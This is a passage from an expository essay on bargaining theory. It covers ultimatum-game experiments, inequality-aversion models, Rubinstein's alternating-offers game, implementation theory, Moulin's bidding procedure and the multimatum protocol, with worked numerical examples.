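Other kinds of uncertainty lead to other divisions. Serrano surveys the Nash program, the search for games whose equilibria match axiomatic solutions. In one model from the survey, by Van Essen (2014), agents make errors in stating their demands, and the only equilibrium with trade approaches the Nash solution as the errors become negligible. Anbarci and Boyd (2011) instead take the probabilities of breakdown as given and get the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Rasmusen lets bargainers choose how tough to be, where tougher bargaining makes breakdown more likely, and gets an even split. Intuitively, whoever has the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

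Experience is not a reliable substitute for uncertainty. In fictitious play, a learning process, each agent chooses the best response to the other's past behavior. According to Serrano, this process almost always converges in the demand game, but the 2014 paper that proved this gives no condition under which it reaches the equilibrium with the Nash division.

### How people play the ultimatum game

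In 1982 Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze had 21 pairs of students in Cologne play the ultimatum game. One student in each pair proposed how to divide a sum of between 4 and 10 German marks, and the other accepted or refused. Proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and the most common offer was half. A week later, after time to think it over, they still offered 32 per cent.

Hundreds of experiments later, the picture is much the same. Tisserand (2014), in *Ultimatum game*, combined 97 observations from 42 articles and found an average offer of 42.3 per cent. Among the many variables in that analysis, only being an economist had a significant effect on the amount offered. Schank and Miller bring together several meta-analyses, with these results:

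| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average offer | 41.5% |
| Most common offer | 50% |
| Offers of 10% or less | under 4% of offers |
| Average of the lowest offers responders would accept | 27.1% |
| Offers refused | 16% |

Nearly everyone refuses an offer of zero and almost nobody refuses an offer of half, with the refusal rate falling roughly in a straight line between them. Suppose a proposer cares only about money and faces responders who follow that line exactly. An offer of 10 per cent leaves the proposer 90 per cent, but only a fifth of responders accept it, so it earns 18 per cent on average. An offer of 40 per cent earns 48 per cent, and an offer of half earns 50 per cent, the most the proposer can get. A selfish proposer should therefore make large offers to these responders, so a large offer need not be a sign of generosity. The responders who turn down money are the ones who clearly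 depart from self-interest.

Schank and Miller find it puzzling that offers exceed what responders would accept by an average of 14 percentage points, because a stingier proposer could exploit the gap. This is partly because proposers usually face strangers. The average responder would accept 27 per cent, but many would reject it, and the proposer cannot tell which responders would.

Fear of refusal does not fully explain why people share, however. In the dictator game the other person cannot refuse, so a selfish player would keep everything. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Engel in which 64 per cent of dictators gave something.

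Responders also care about more than the amounts. The review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* describes an experiment in which responders who had worked to earn the initial sum refused unequal offers more often than those who had been given it.

### Aversion to inequality

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known model of such behaviour. In its two-player form, a person who gets x while the other gets y has the utility

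U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The number α measures how much the person dislikes getting less than others, and β how much they dislike getting more. If both are zero, only the person's own payoff counts. The model compares amounts of money, which have a common unit, so it doesn't require comparing Ann's utility with Bob's.

A responder who is offered a share s below one half gets s − α(1 − 2s) by accepting and 0 by refusing, so accepting is better when s is above α/(1 + 2α). A proposer who gives up one more dollar loses that dollar but narrows the lead by two dollars, which is worth 2β. A proposer with β below 0.5 therefore offers no more than is needed to avoid a refusal.

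*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of these two numbers from 40 articles. The average was 0.467 for α (being behind) and 0.331 for β (being ahead). A responder with the average α would refuse offers below 24 per cent, close to the 27 per cent in the experiments. A proposer with the average β who knew this responder's α would offer exactly 24 per cent, well below the 42 per cent that proposers actually offer.

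Differences between people close most of this gap. In Fehr and Schmidt's original calibration, α is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for another 30 per cent, 1 for another 30 per cent and 4 for the remaining 10 per cent. The lowest offers these groups accept are 0, 25, 33 and 44 per cent respectively. A purely selfish proposer who knows these proportions does best to offer a third and risk refusal by the most averse tenth. The calibration also gives 30 per cent of people a β of 0.25 and 40 per cent a β of 0.6; the first group would offer 44 per cent and the second would offer half. If α and β are independent, the average offer is 43 per cent. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the proportions to match earlier ultimatum experiments. The calibration also implies that responders refuse only 3 per cent of offers, when in fact they refuse 16 per cent.

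The estimates behind these averages vary widely. In 57 of the 145 estimates of α, people did not mind being behind or even liked it. Nunnari and Pozzi found that being behind hurt more than being ahead in only about 40 per cent of the studies' paired estimates, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assumed that it hurts at least as much. Nunnari and Pozzi also found larger values of α in strategic games than in tasks where one person decides alone. I suspect that part of what looks like dislike of inequality in the ultimatum game is retaliation against a proposer who has been mean. The basic model cannot represent retaliation because it depends only on who gets what.

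Pure self-interest therefore fails to explain how people play this game, especially how responders play it. *Experimental Evidence on Attitudes Toward Inequality and Fairness* (2025) reviews a large literature in which many people give up some of their own gain for a fairer distribution, although they differ in what they consider fair. The Fehr–Schmidt model keeps equilibrium reasoning but changes the utility function. But the near-equal offers in the laboratory depend on responders who are willing to lose money to punish a bad offer, so we can learn little from them about what the ultimatum game's rules can guarantee. If everyone knew that the responders cared only about their own payoff, a selfish proposer could offer almost nothing.

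Even when players are fair-minded, more than one division can be an equilibrium. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) combines a dislike of being behind with a moral motive, under which people ask how they would fare if everyone acted as they do. Strengthening these motives raises the lowest offer that a Nash equilibrium can sustain and narrows the range of equilibria. In one example, adding the dislike of being behind to the moral motive narrows the range from 2–8 to 3–7.

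## Does bargaining over time lead to a fair split?

Bob is weak in the ultimatum game because his refusal ends the talks. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a protocol in which whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, until one of the two agents accepts. If both agents dislike delay, this protocol usually has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### The alternating-offers game

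Suppose two players divide one unit of money, and each wants as much as possible, as soon as possible. A unit received next round is worth δ1 to player 1 today and δ2 to player 2. These discount factors lie between 0 and 1 and are higher for more patient players. Player 1 makes the first offer, past offers are not binding, and there is no limit on the number of rounds.

Nash equilibrium alone still permits any division. If player 1 vows never to accept less than 90 per cent, player 2 can do no better than take the other 10. Subgame perfection rules out this vow because, unless player 1 is extremely patient, it would rather accept 89 per cent now than wait a round for 90.

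Without a last round, we cannot solve the game by working backwards. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that does not need a last round. Let m be the least that player 1 gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it proposes first, and let M be the most that player 2 gets when it proposes first.

- Suppose player 1 proposes. If player 2 refuses, it can get at most M next round, which is worth δ2M today. It therefore accepts anything above δ2M, and player 1 can secure the rest: m ≥ 1 − δ2M.
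- Suppose player 2 proposes. Player 1 can refuse and get at least m next round, which is worth δ1m today. That leaves player 2 with at most the rest: M ≤ 1 − δ1m.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2m, and therefore

m ≥ (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

The same argument with "least" and "most" swapped shows that player 1 can never get more than this amount. So in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 gets exactly (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2), and player 2 accepts at once.

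| First proposer's δ | Responder's δ | First proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.345 | 0.655 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the responder gets 0.474 because receiving 0.526 next round is worth 0.474 to it today. In the last row, the responder puts no value on the next round, so its right to make a counter-offer is useless and the result is the same as in the ultimatum game.

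The split depends heavily on the form of the delay cost. Suppose two players are dividing a dollar, player 1 proposes first, and each round of delay costs player 1 one cent and player 2 two cents, however much they end up with. Player 1 gets the whole dollar. If the costs are swapped, player 1 gets one cent. A one-cent difference in cost decides almost the entire split because the player with the lower cost can always afford to wait one more round.

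### Why Ann and Bob approach the Nash solution

Now let Ann and Bob divide their unit of the good, and suppose that a round of delay multiplies the utility of each by the same δ. Let Ann's share be x when she proposes and y when Bob does. Each offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and waiting a round to propose:

y = δx and √(1 − x) = δ√(1 − y).

Squaring the second equation and substituting for y gives 1 − x = δ²(1 − δx), so

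x = (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³).

At δ = 0.9, Ann gets 0.70 if she proposes first and 0.63 if Bob does. At δ = 0.99, she gets 0.670 or 0.663. As δ approaches 1, both shares approach two thirds, which is what Ann gets under the Nash solution, the division with the largest product of gains.

This happens because the product of the two agents' utilities is the same under both proposals. Moving from Ann's proposal to Bob's multiplies her utility by δ and divides his by δ. At δ = 0.9, the product is 0.767 under both proposals, while the largest possible product is 0.770. The proposals lie on opposite sides of the division with the largest product, so as δ approaches 1 and they move together, they can only meet at that division. The argument doesn't depend on the square root, so it works for other utility functions too.

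Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established this convergence for two versions of the game. In one, the agents are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but after each refusal the talks break down for good with probability p, so the chance of continuing, 1 − p, replaces δ. If p is 10 per cent and a breakdown leaves both agents with nothing, Ann again gets 0.70 as the first proposer.

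However, Bob's square root describes his attitude to lotteries only in the version with a risk of breakdown. In the version with impatience, it describes how he trades quantity against delay. At δ = 0.9, Bob would give up 19 per cent of his share to get the rest one round sooner, because 0.9² = 0.81, while Ann would give up only 10 per cent. The same preferences can also be described by giving both of them linear utility and Bob a discount factor of 0.81. The formula for money then gives Ann (1 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.81), which is 0.70 again.

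In the version with impatient agents, Bob gets a third because he is less willing to wait for the good, even if he is not especially averse to risk. The result is the Nash solution only if the utilities represent the agents' attitudes to delay, and these may differ from the utilities Nash derived from choices among lotteries.

### Patience and equity

Bargaining over time leads to a much more equitable split than the ultimatum game does. Measured as a fraction of the largest gain each agent could get, Bob's gain is smaller than Ann's. At δ = 0.9, he gets 0.55 if Ann proposes first and 0.61 if he does. When offers follow each other very quickly, he gets 0.58 whoever proposes first, which is close to the highest possible value for the worse-off agent, about 0.62.

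Fast offers remove the advantage of going first, but not the advantage of patience. Of the two players with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the more patient one gets 0.69 when it proposes first and 0.655 when it responds. If we divide each round into ever shorter ones, both figures approach 0.67. Fast offers also answer a practical objection to the model, that someone who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait long before making a counter-offer.

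An agent's discount rate measures how fast a payment loses value as it is delayed. Vartiainen shows that two agents with linear utility and discount rates r1 and r2 approach a split in which the first gets r2/(r1 + r2). An agent whose rate is half its opponent's therefore gets two thirds of the money, however quickly they exchange offers.

Bob's guarantee of 0.58 therefore depends on his being as patient as Ann. If his discount rate were ten times hers, his share would approach 1/21 of the good, which would give him 22 per cent of his largest gain. His share approaches zero as he becomes more impatient, so the rules alone set no minimum. Someone who needs money for this month's rent is likely to be the impatient party and so to get worse terms.

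A designer can weaken the effect of patience by adding a risk of breakdown. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues model impatience and this risk together. When offers follow each other quickly, the outcome maximises a product in which each agent's gain has the exponent 1/(λ + r), where r is the agent's discount rate and λ is the rate at which the talks break down at random. If λ is much larger than both discount rates, the exponents are nearly equal. Suppose Ann discounts at 5 per cent a year and Bob at 50 per cent. Without a risk of breakdown, Bob gets 5 per cent of the good. With a random cut-off that comes after about ten weeks on average and leaves both with nothing, he gets 31 per cent. In equilibrium they agree at once, so nothing is lost to a breakdown. But the cut-off does not offset Bob's dislike of risk, so even a very high risk of breakdown would leave him with no more than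 a third.

### Alternating offers in the laboratory

It is hard to test whether patience brings better terms, because real delays are long and experimental sessions are short. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, solved this problem by holding all the bargaining in one session and postponing the payments after each refusal. In their experiment, 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, each bargained over 50 dollars ten times, in pairs redrawn at random before each game. In the main treatment, a refusal delayed one player's money by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. After every refusal there was also a 25 per cent chance that the game would end with nothing for either player.

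In the last five games, the students with the shorter delays demanded 54.7 per cent on average when they proposed first, against 51.5 per cent for those with the monthly delays. The difference was statistically clear and in the direction the theory predicts. But about half of all first proposals were equal splits, and the average demand across all treatments was 53 per cent. Even without the delays, the chance of termination would justify a demand of 57 per cent for selfish players who don't mind risk.

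The advantage also seemed to depend on the possibility of same-day payment. When the researchers delayed everyone's payments by a week, the two groups' demands no longer differed significantly. In another treatment, each refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, but one player was always paid a week later than the other. That player demanded more, 53.3 against 51.9 per cent. Constant discount rates cannot explain this difference, because they make the extra week irrelevant. A particular preference for money paid today can explain it, because only the other player could lose a same-day payment by refusing.

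Kim and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Manzini (2001), the only earlier one with real delays in payment. Manzini measured people's patience and told their opponents about it, but the opponents hardly changed their offers in response. Perhaps people find it easier to exploit a visible difference between a week and a month than a number describing somebody's patience. In *Patience Is Power*, too, the students' own measured patience had little connection with what they demanded.

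The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that a random cut-off is harmless. The students accepted only about 75 per cent of first proposals, although the theory predicts they would accept all of them, and roughly a tenth of the games ended without an agreement. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that a proposer in Rubinstein's model can ask for more without losing anything, up to the exact point at which the other player would refuse. A proposer who has to guess where that point lies will sometimes ask for too much. Responders may also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, fitted their behaviour with a model of gradual adjustment and a bias towards refusing inequitable offers.

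### When an outside option matters

An alternative worth 0.4 to Ann raises her share under the Nash solution to 0.80 if it is treated as her disagreement payoff. In the alternating-offers game, the same alternative may not raise her share at all.

If an agent can leave the talks after refusing an offer, this outside option affects the division only if it is worth more than what the agent would get by continuing. With fast offers, Ann can expect about 0.67 if she stays, so Bob can ignore her threat to leave for 0.4. If her outside option were worth more than 0.67, Bob would have to match it, but he would have no reason to offer more.

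Bob has a rival offer of 0.36 of a unit, slightly more than the third he would get without it. If Ann knows about the offer, she gives him 0.36 and keeps 0.64. If we instead used the rival offer as his disagreement payoff in the Nash solution, he would get 0.66, almost twice as much. According to Binmore and colleagues in the 1989 survey, economists who study wage negotiations have often made this substitution.

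An alternative's value thus depends on how the agent comes to use it. If chance ends the talks and Ann then falls back on her 0.4, she does get 0.80, because she now risks losing less each time she refuses an offer. Income during the talks has a similar effect. In a strike over wages, the relevant disagreement payoffs are the incomes of the workers and the firm while the strike lasts. A designer who wants to protect a poor agent might therefore do more good by supporting the agent during the negotiations than by arranging a modest job offer elsewhere, which the agent would never take up.

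This result depends on when the agents may leave. In the version above, someone who wants to leave must first hear an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. In 1987 Shaked examined a market in which traders make quick deals by telephone and a proposer can hang up as soon as the other refuses. A proposer can then call an offer final. The other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the outcome is no longer unique.

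### Where uniqueness fails

Bargaining between two agents can have many equilibria even when neither has an outside option. If they must divide a dollar into whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, every division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome, because a round of delay reduces the value of an agent's share by less than one cent. Equal fixed costs of delay also produce many equilibria, some with wasteful refusals. Busch and Wen (1995) found in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that there can also be multiple equilibria when the agents' payoffs during disagreement come from another game they play with each other.

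The failure is more serious when three or more agents must all agree. Threats of punishment can then sustain any division, as the previous section explained, and an example by Shaked shows that this takes little patience. Three players take turns proposing how to divide a unit of money, all with a discount factor of at least one half. Suppose they all expect player 1 to get everything. Player 2 could instead propose half for itself, half for player 1 and nothing for player 3. But everyone then expects player 3 to get the whole unit next round if it refuses. That is worth at least half a unit to player 3 today, so it refuses, and player 2 gains nothing.

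A third player makes such a difference because the proposer then has two responders to win over. The most a responder can expect for refusing is the whole unit next round, which is worth δ today, so a responder will accept an offer slightly above δ. With one responder, this leaves the proposer almost 1 − δ. With two, the proposer would have to offer more than 2δ in total, which exceeds the unit once δ reaches one half. With eleven players, δ only has to reach 0.1. Once the required offers exceed the unit, the equity guarantee is 0, as in the ultimatum game.

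The usual fix is to consider only stationary strategies. An agent with such a strategy makes the same proposal on each of its turns and judges an offer only by what it would get, so agents can't be rewarded for refusing an unfair proposal. Only one equilibrium remains, in which the three players get shares in the proportions 1 : δ : δ². At δ = 0.9, these are 37, 33 and 30 per cent, and they approach a third each as offers become faster. For more general utilities, Vartiainen reports that all stationary equilibria approach a Nash solution weighted by patience, provided the boundary of the feasible utilities has no kinks.

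Kultti and Vartiainen's *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* adopts stationary strategies explicitly to avoid the vast number of equilibria. Others defend these strategies because simple strategies are more plausible than complicated ones. The 1989 survey objects that a strategy also contains beliefs about what the other agents will do, and that under stationary strategies those beliefs do not change with experience. If a player is supposed to offer an equal split but has demanded 60 per cent every time so far, its opponent must still expect an equal split next time. Stationary strategies also exclude punishment and reciprocity, which are common in human dealings, and a designer cannot forbid agents to remember what has happened.

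Vijay Krishna and Roberto Serrano changed the rules instead. In their 1996 version, which Vartiainen describes, an agent who accepts its share can take it and leave while the others bargain over the rest. If player 2 makes an offer that player 1 likes, player 1 can now take its share, however much player 3 would gain by refusing. Players 2 and 3 are then in a two-person game, which has a unique equilibrium without any restriction on memory. The same reasoning extends to four or more players. With three equally patient players who have linear utility, the split again approaches equal thirds as the time between offers shrinks.

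## Can rules be written so that every equilibrium is fair?

Rubinstein started with a protocol and worked out its equilibrium. A designer would rather choose a fair division first and then look for rules that lead self-interested agents to it. The Nash program, the search for games whose equilibria match a given solution, can help. Nash began it in 1953 with the smoothed demand game, and *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys the games others have added since.

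A protocol fully implements a rule when its equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the rule selects, whatever the agents' preferences. The matching protocol has three different equilibria, so it can't fully implement a rule that selects a single division. If a protocol fully implements a fair rule, the outcome is fair whichever equilibrium the agents reach.

### A designer who does not know the preferences

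A designer who knew Ann's and Bob's utility functions could calculate the fair division and impose it. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) sets out the standard model, in which the designer knows less than the agents do. In the simplest version, the agents know each other's preferences and the designer knows neither's. The same rules then have to work whether Bob has linear utility or is risk-averse.

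*Mechanism Design* (Maskin 2007) shows with a small example that rules can be written so that every equilibrium is fair. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, whose rankings of the fuels depend on how much they care about the future. The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second.

| | First consumer's ranking | Second consumer's ranking | Fuel the authority wants |
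|---|---|---|---|
| They care about the present | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| They care about the future | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

Asking the consumers which row is true does not help. The first prefers gas to oil in both rows and the second prefers oil to gas in both, so each would give the same answer whichever row is true. Instead, the authority has the first consumer choose "top" or "bottom" while the second chooses "left" or "right".

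| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

If the consumers care about the present, the second does better with "left" whatever the first does. The first then prefers "top", which gives oil. If they care about the future, the first does better with "bottom" whatever the second does. The second then prefers "right", which gives gas. Each case has only one equilibrium, and it produces the fuel the authority wants.

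Many procedures in the Nash program are less useful to a designer because their rules refer to the agents' utilities. Serrano notes that a planner usually doesn't know these utilities, although theorists can often restate the rules in physical terms, with agents demanding shares of a good instead of amounts of utility. In an extreme case, the protocol carries out a division only if everyone agrees on it and it is the one the solution picks, and otherwise imposes a bad outcome. The designer must then know in advance which division the solution picks, and the same design would work for any solution, fair or unfair.

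No restatement lets fixed physical rules produce the egalitarian solution. Rescaling Bob's utility changes the division that this solution selects, but not his choices. Under fixed physical rules, Ann and Bob would therefore behave the same way and reach the same division whatever the scale. The same problem rules out the utilitarian solution, unless the designer writes a comparison of Ann's and Bob's utility units into the rules.

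### Why Nash equilibrium is not enough

Eric Maskin found in the 1970s that any rule a protocol can fully implement in Nash equilibrium must have a property now called Maskin monotonicity. If the rule selects an outcome and people's preferences then change, it must still select that outcome unless someone has come to prefer some other outcome to it.

Suppose a Nash equilibrium produces an outcome under the agents' old preferences, and their preferences then change without any alternative overtaking that outcome in anyone's ranking. Nobody could gain by deviating before, so nobody can gain by deviating now, and the equilibrium survives. If the rule now selects a different outcome, the protocol has an equilibrium that the designer does not want.

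The Nash and KS solutions both fail this test. Suppose Bob's utility is at first linear in his share, so that both solutions divide the good equally, and then changes to the square root of his share. He now finds gambles less attractive but ranks the sure divisions as before, so no outcome has risen above the equal split in his ranking. Monotonicity therefore requires the equal split to remain the solution, but both solutions now give Ann more than half.

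Serrano (1996) shows in *A comment on the Nash program and the theory of implementation* that among the major cooperative solutions, only the core is Maskin monotonic. The core consists of the outcomes that no group of agents could improve on by breaking away. Neither Ann nor Bob can get anything alone, so their core contains every efficient division, including those that leave one of them with almost nothing.

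The problem is harder with only two agents. With three or more, Maskin monotonicity is necessary and, under a mild extra condition, also sufficient. A protocol has to punish whoever departs from equilibrium, but with two agents, as Maskin points out, it can be hard to tell which one did.

According to Maskin and Tomas Sjöström's survey *Implementation Theory* (2002), protocols can implement even rules that are not monotonic if the designer assumes more about how agents reason and relies on a refinement of Nash equilibrium, such as subgame perfection. If an approximation is enough, Serrano's 2003 survey reports that a designer who may use lotteries can come close to almost any rule in plain Nash equilibrium, provided the rule does not depend on arbitrary utility scales.

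### Bidding for the right to propose

Hervé Moulin's procedure of 1984 fully implements the KS solution in subgame-perfect equilibrium. It works for any number of agents, but the version for two is the easiest to follow:

1. Ann and Bob each bid a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's bid.
2. The higher bidder proposes a division. If they tie, Ann proposes.
3. The other agent accepts the proposal or refuses it.
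4. After a refusal, the agent who refused makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid. Otherwise, both get nothing.

A high bid wins the right to propose, but it also strengthens the opponent. Suppose Ann wins with a bid of p. If Bob refuses her proposal, he gets the whole good with probability p, and that chance is worth 2p to him. She therefore has to offer him a share that he also values at 2p, which is p² of the good, and she keeps 1 − p². If Bob wins with the same bid, refusing is worth p to Ann, so he has to leave her a share of p.

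| Winning bid | Ann's share if she wins | Ann's share if Bob wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.7 |

At a bid of 0.5, both agents want to outbid each other, while at 0.7 both would rather lose. They are indifferent between winning and losing only at 0.618, where the division is the Kalai-Smorodinsky (KS) solution.

Whatever Bob bids, Ann can either match him and propose or bid less and let him propose, and the better option gives her at least 0.618 of her largest gain. Bob can secure the same fraction of his largest gain, or get as close to it as he likes, by bidding just above or just below Ann. The equity guarantee is therefore 0.618, the highest any division allows on this scale. The rules use only shares and probabilities, so the designer does not need to know Bob's attitude to risk.

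The smoothed demand game and alternating offers reach the Nash solution only in the limit. Serrano notes that J. V. Howard's sequential procedure of 1992 reaches it exactly. A short, similar game shows how this can work. Ann names a reference share y for herself. Bob then proposes a share x for her and a probability p that the talks continue. If they continue, Ann chooses between x and a gamble that gives her y with probability p and otherwise leaves both with nothing.

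Ann accepts x if it is at least py. Bob wants p to be as high as possible, so he sets it to x/y. His expected utility is then x/y times 2√(1 − x), which is the Nash product divided by y, and he cannot change y. If y is two thirds or more, he therefore proposes the Nash division. Ann's expected payoff is x²/y, so she gains by lowering y until it reaches two thirds. If she goes any lower, Bob gives her only y. She therefore names two thirds, and because p is then 1, the Nash division is certain.

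### The multimatum

In both games, Bob gets less than half of the good because he fears gambles that never take place in equilibrium. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes a rule and a protocol that depend only on how each agent ranks the possible outcomes.

One way to measure an agent's utility from an outcome is by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent ranks no higher. If Ann gets 80 per cent of a good and Bob gets the rest, Ann does at least as well as in 80 per cent of the possible divisions, so her utility is 0.8. By the same measure, Bob's is 0.2. His utility is still 0.2 if he values his share by its square root, because the square root affects how he ranks gambles but not how he ranks divisions.

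On this scale, the agents trade utility one for one. Raising Ann's share from 0.8 to 1 previously added a fifth of her utility range and took away 45 per cent of Bob's. Now it adds 0.2 to her utility and subtracts 0.2 from his. Echenique and Núñez prove that two utility scales are comparable in this sense only if both come from the same measure of the size of sets of outcomes. They do not claim to settle the ethics of comparing people. Their scale extends the common practice of evaluating school assignments by counting how many pupils get their first, second or third choice.

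The compromise is the outcome that makes the lower of the two utilities as high as possible. If every division has equal weight, the compromise for Ann and Bob is the equal split, which gives each a utility of 0.5. Counting wasteful divisions as outcomes too would raise both utilities to 0.75, but the split would still be equal.

The protocol that implements this rule is the multimatum, which has four moves:

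1. Ann offers a set of outcomes.
2. Bob picks one of them, which ends the game, or refuses the whole set.
3. If he refuses, he offers a set of his own, which must be at least as large as hers.
4. Ann must pick an outcome from his set.

Without the size rule, Bob could refuse and offer a set containing only the division that gives him everything. Under the rule, the smaller Ann's set is, the smaller Bob's can be. Suppose she offers only the divisions that give her 90 per cent or more, a set of size 0.1. Bob refuses and offers the divisions that give her 10 per cent or less, also a set of size 0.1. The best she can pick is 10 per cent. A larger first offer protects her from such a reply, but it also gives Bob more to choose from.

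| Shares Ann offers to choose from | Her share if Bob picks | Her share if Bob refuses | Bob's better move | Ann ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | refuse | 0.1 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | refuse | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | pick | 0.4 |

She does best by offering exactly half of the divisions, and the good is split equally.

The main theorem is that the outcomes of the multimatum's subgame-perfect equilibria are exactly the compromises if, at every compromise, each agent would prefer some nearby outcome. Under the same condition, the agents' utilities at a compromise are equal and at least one half. If they were less than one half, the outcomes that Ann ranks no higher than the compromise and those that Bob ranks no higher would together make up less than the whole set of outcomes. Some outcome would then be better for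 both, so the compromise would not be efficient.

Each agent can secure one half without knowing anything about the other's preferences. Ann can offer the half of the outcomes that she likes best. If Bob picks one, she gets an outcome from her preferred half. If he refuses, his set must contain at least half of all outcomes, so it includes at least one at or above her halfway mark. Bob can also secure one half. If Ann's set contains at least half of the outcomes, he can find one in his own preferred half. If it is smaller, he can refuse and offer only outcomes that he likes. For Ann and Bob, only the equal split gives both of them one half, so every Nash equilibrium leads to it, even if we allow empty threats.

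Agents need to know more when their interests partly coincide. Suppose Bob comes to like an equal split best and dislikes getting more just as much as getting less. He is then easier to please, and the compromise moves from a half to two thirds for Ann, which gives each of them a utility of 0.67. To get this share, Ann has to know Bob's new preferences and fit her offer to them. This example, adapted from Echenique and Núñez, also shows that their rule is not Maskin monotonic, because it no longer selects the equal split even though that split has risen to the top of Bob's ranking.

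### Who decides how large a set is?

The guarantee of one half depends on how the designer measures sets of outcomes. Suppose the designer gives half the total weight to divisions in which Ann gets more than 90 per cent, and spreads the other half over the rest. The compromise is now 90 per cent for Ann. Both agents still have a utility of exactly 0.5 on the new scale. Measured by his square-root utility, however, Bob gets only 32 per cent of his largest gain.

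Echenique and Núñez prove that, for any efficient outcome that is nobody's favourite, some measure makes it the compromise. A designer can therefore present almost any efficient division as fair and use the multimatum to implement it. They suggest that the measure should be a natural and accepted way of judging size, and leave deriving it from principles to later work.

Even equal weights for Ann and Bob, which seem natural, depend on how we describe the outcomes. If they are dividing land and we list the divisions by the side length of Ann's square plot instead of its area, equal weights give her a quarter of the land. I would trust the measure more if the agents accepted it before they knew what they would divide.

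The rule can also disadvantage people with generous preferences. Echenique and Núñez apply it to two people who are dividing a dollar and dislike inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt describe. If neither dislikes being ahead very strongly, the one who dislikes it more gets less than half.

### What the agents must know and be unable to do

In most of these protocols, agents must predict how others will respond to moves that never occur in equilibrium, and they can lose a lot if they are wrong. Suppose Ann wins Moulin's bidding with a bid of 0.618 and offers Bob 38 per cent of the good, believing that his utility is a square root. If it is linear, he prefers a 62 per cent chance of everything and refuses. Ann then gets nothing, whether or not Bob wins the right to make the final offer. In the multimatum, she could have secured half without knowing his preferences, but the protocol guarantees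 only 0.50 of each agent's largest gain instead of 0.62.

Critics of subgame-perfect implementation object to its reliance on complete information. Echenique and Núñez reply that the published results do not strictly apply to games like theirs, where agents choose from a continuum of moves.

The agents must also be unable to escape the rules. Nash acknowledged that his negotiation model needs "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Moulin's procedure keeps proposals fair through the risk that both agents end up with nothing, but if that happened, both would want to reopen the talks. Suppose they expect any failure to lead to a new deal that gives Ann 90 per cent. Bob will then accept 10 per cent, and Ann will refuse anything below 90 per cent, even if Bob makes the final offer. Ann therefore gets 90 per cent whatever the two bid.

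The multimatum is less exposed to this problem. If every outcome on the list is efficient, Ann and Bob will never both want to replace the one they reach. But Ann has to pick from Bob's final set, however bad it is for her. If she could get 0.6 elsewhere, she would not accept an equal split, and the protocol would have to force her to stay. Echenique and Núñez leave outside options to future research. Their protocol also works only for two agents, and they think it would be difficult to extend to more.

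### Designed protocols in the laboratory

Nobody seems to have tested the multimatum on people yet, but researchers have tested other protocols from the Nash program. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) studied two that should lead to the Shapley value. The Shapley value pays each member of a group the average amount they add when members join one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

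The researchers had 176 students in Osaka divide points in groups of four. Smaller groups could also form, but they usually had fewer points to share. In one protocol, by Eyal Winter, players took turns stating how many points they wanted for joining a group, and a group formed once its members' demands could all be met. In the other, by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, a randomly chosen player proposed a division that everyone else had to accept. If anyone refused, the proposer had to leave with whatever points they could get alone.

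In theory, everyone cooperates under both protocols, and average payoffs equal the Shapley value. In practice, full cooperation occurred in 62 per cent of cases with offers and 40 per cent with demands. These figures include groups that left out only a player who had nothing to contribute. When groups did cooperate fully, average payoffs were close to the Shapley value under the demand protocol but shifted towards an equal division under the offer protocol. The player with nothing to contribute, who should have received nothing, got an average of 13 of 100 points with offers and none with demands.

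The failures may arise partly because these protocols are fair only before chance decides who moves first. *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three players and 100 points. Under Winter's protocol, one player can expect 27 points before the order of play is known, but gets 40 when moving first and 10 when moving last. People who draw a bad position may refuse what the theory predicts they will accept.

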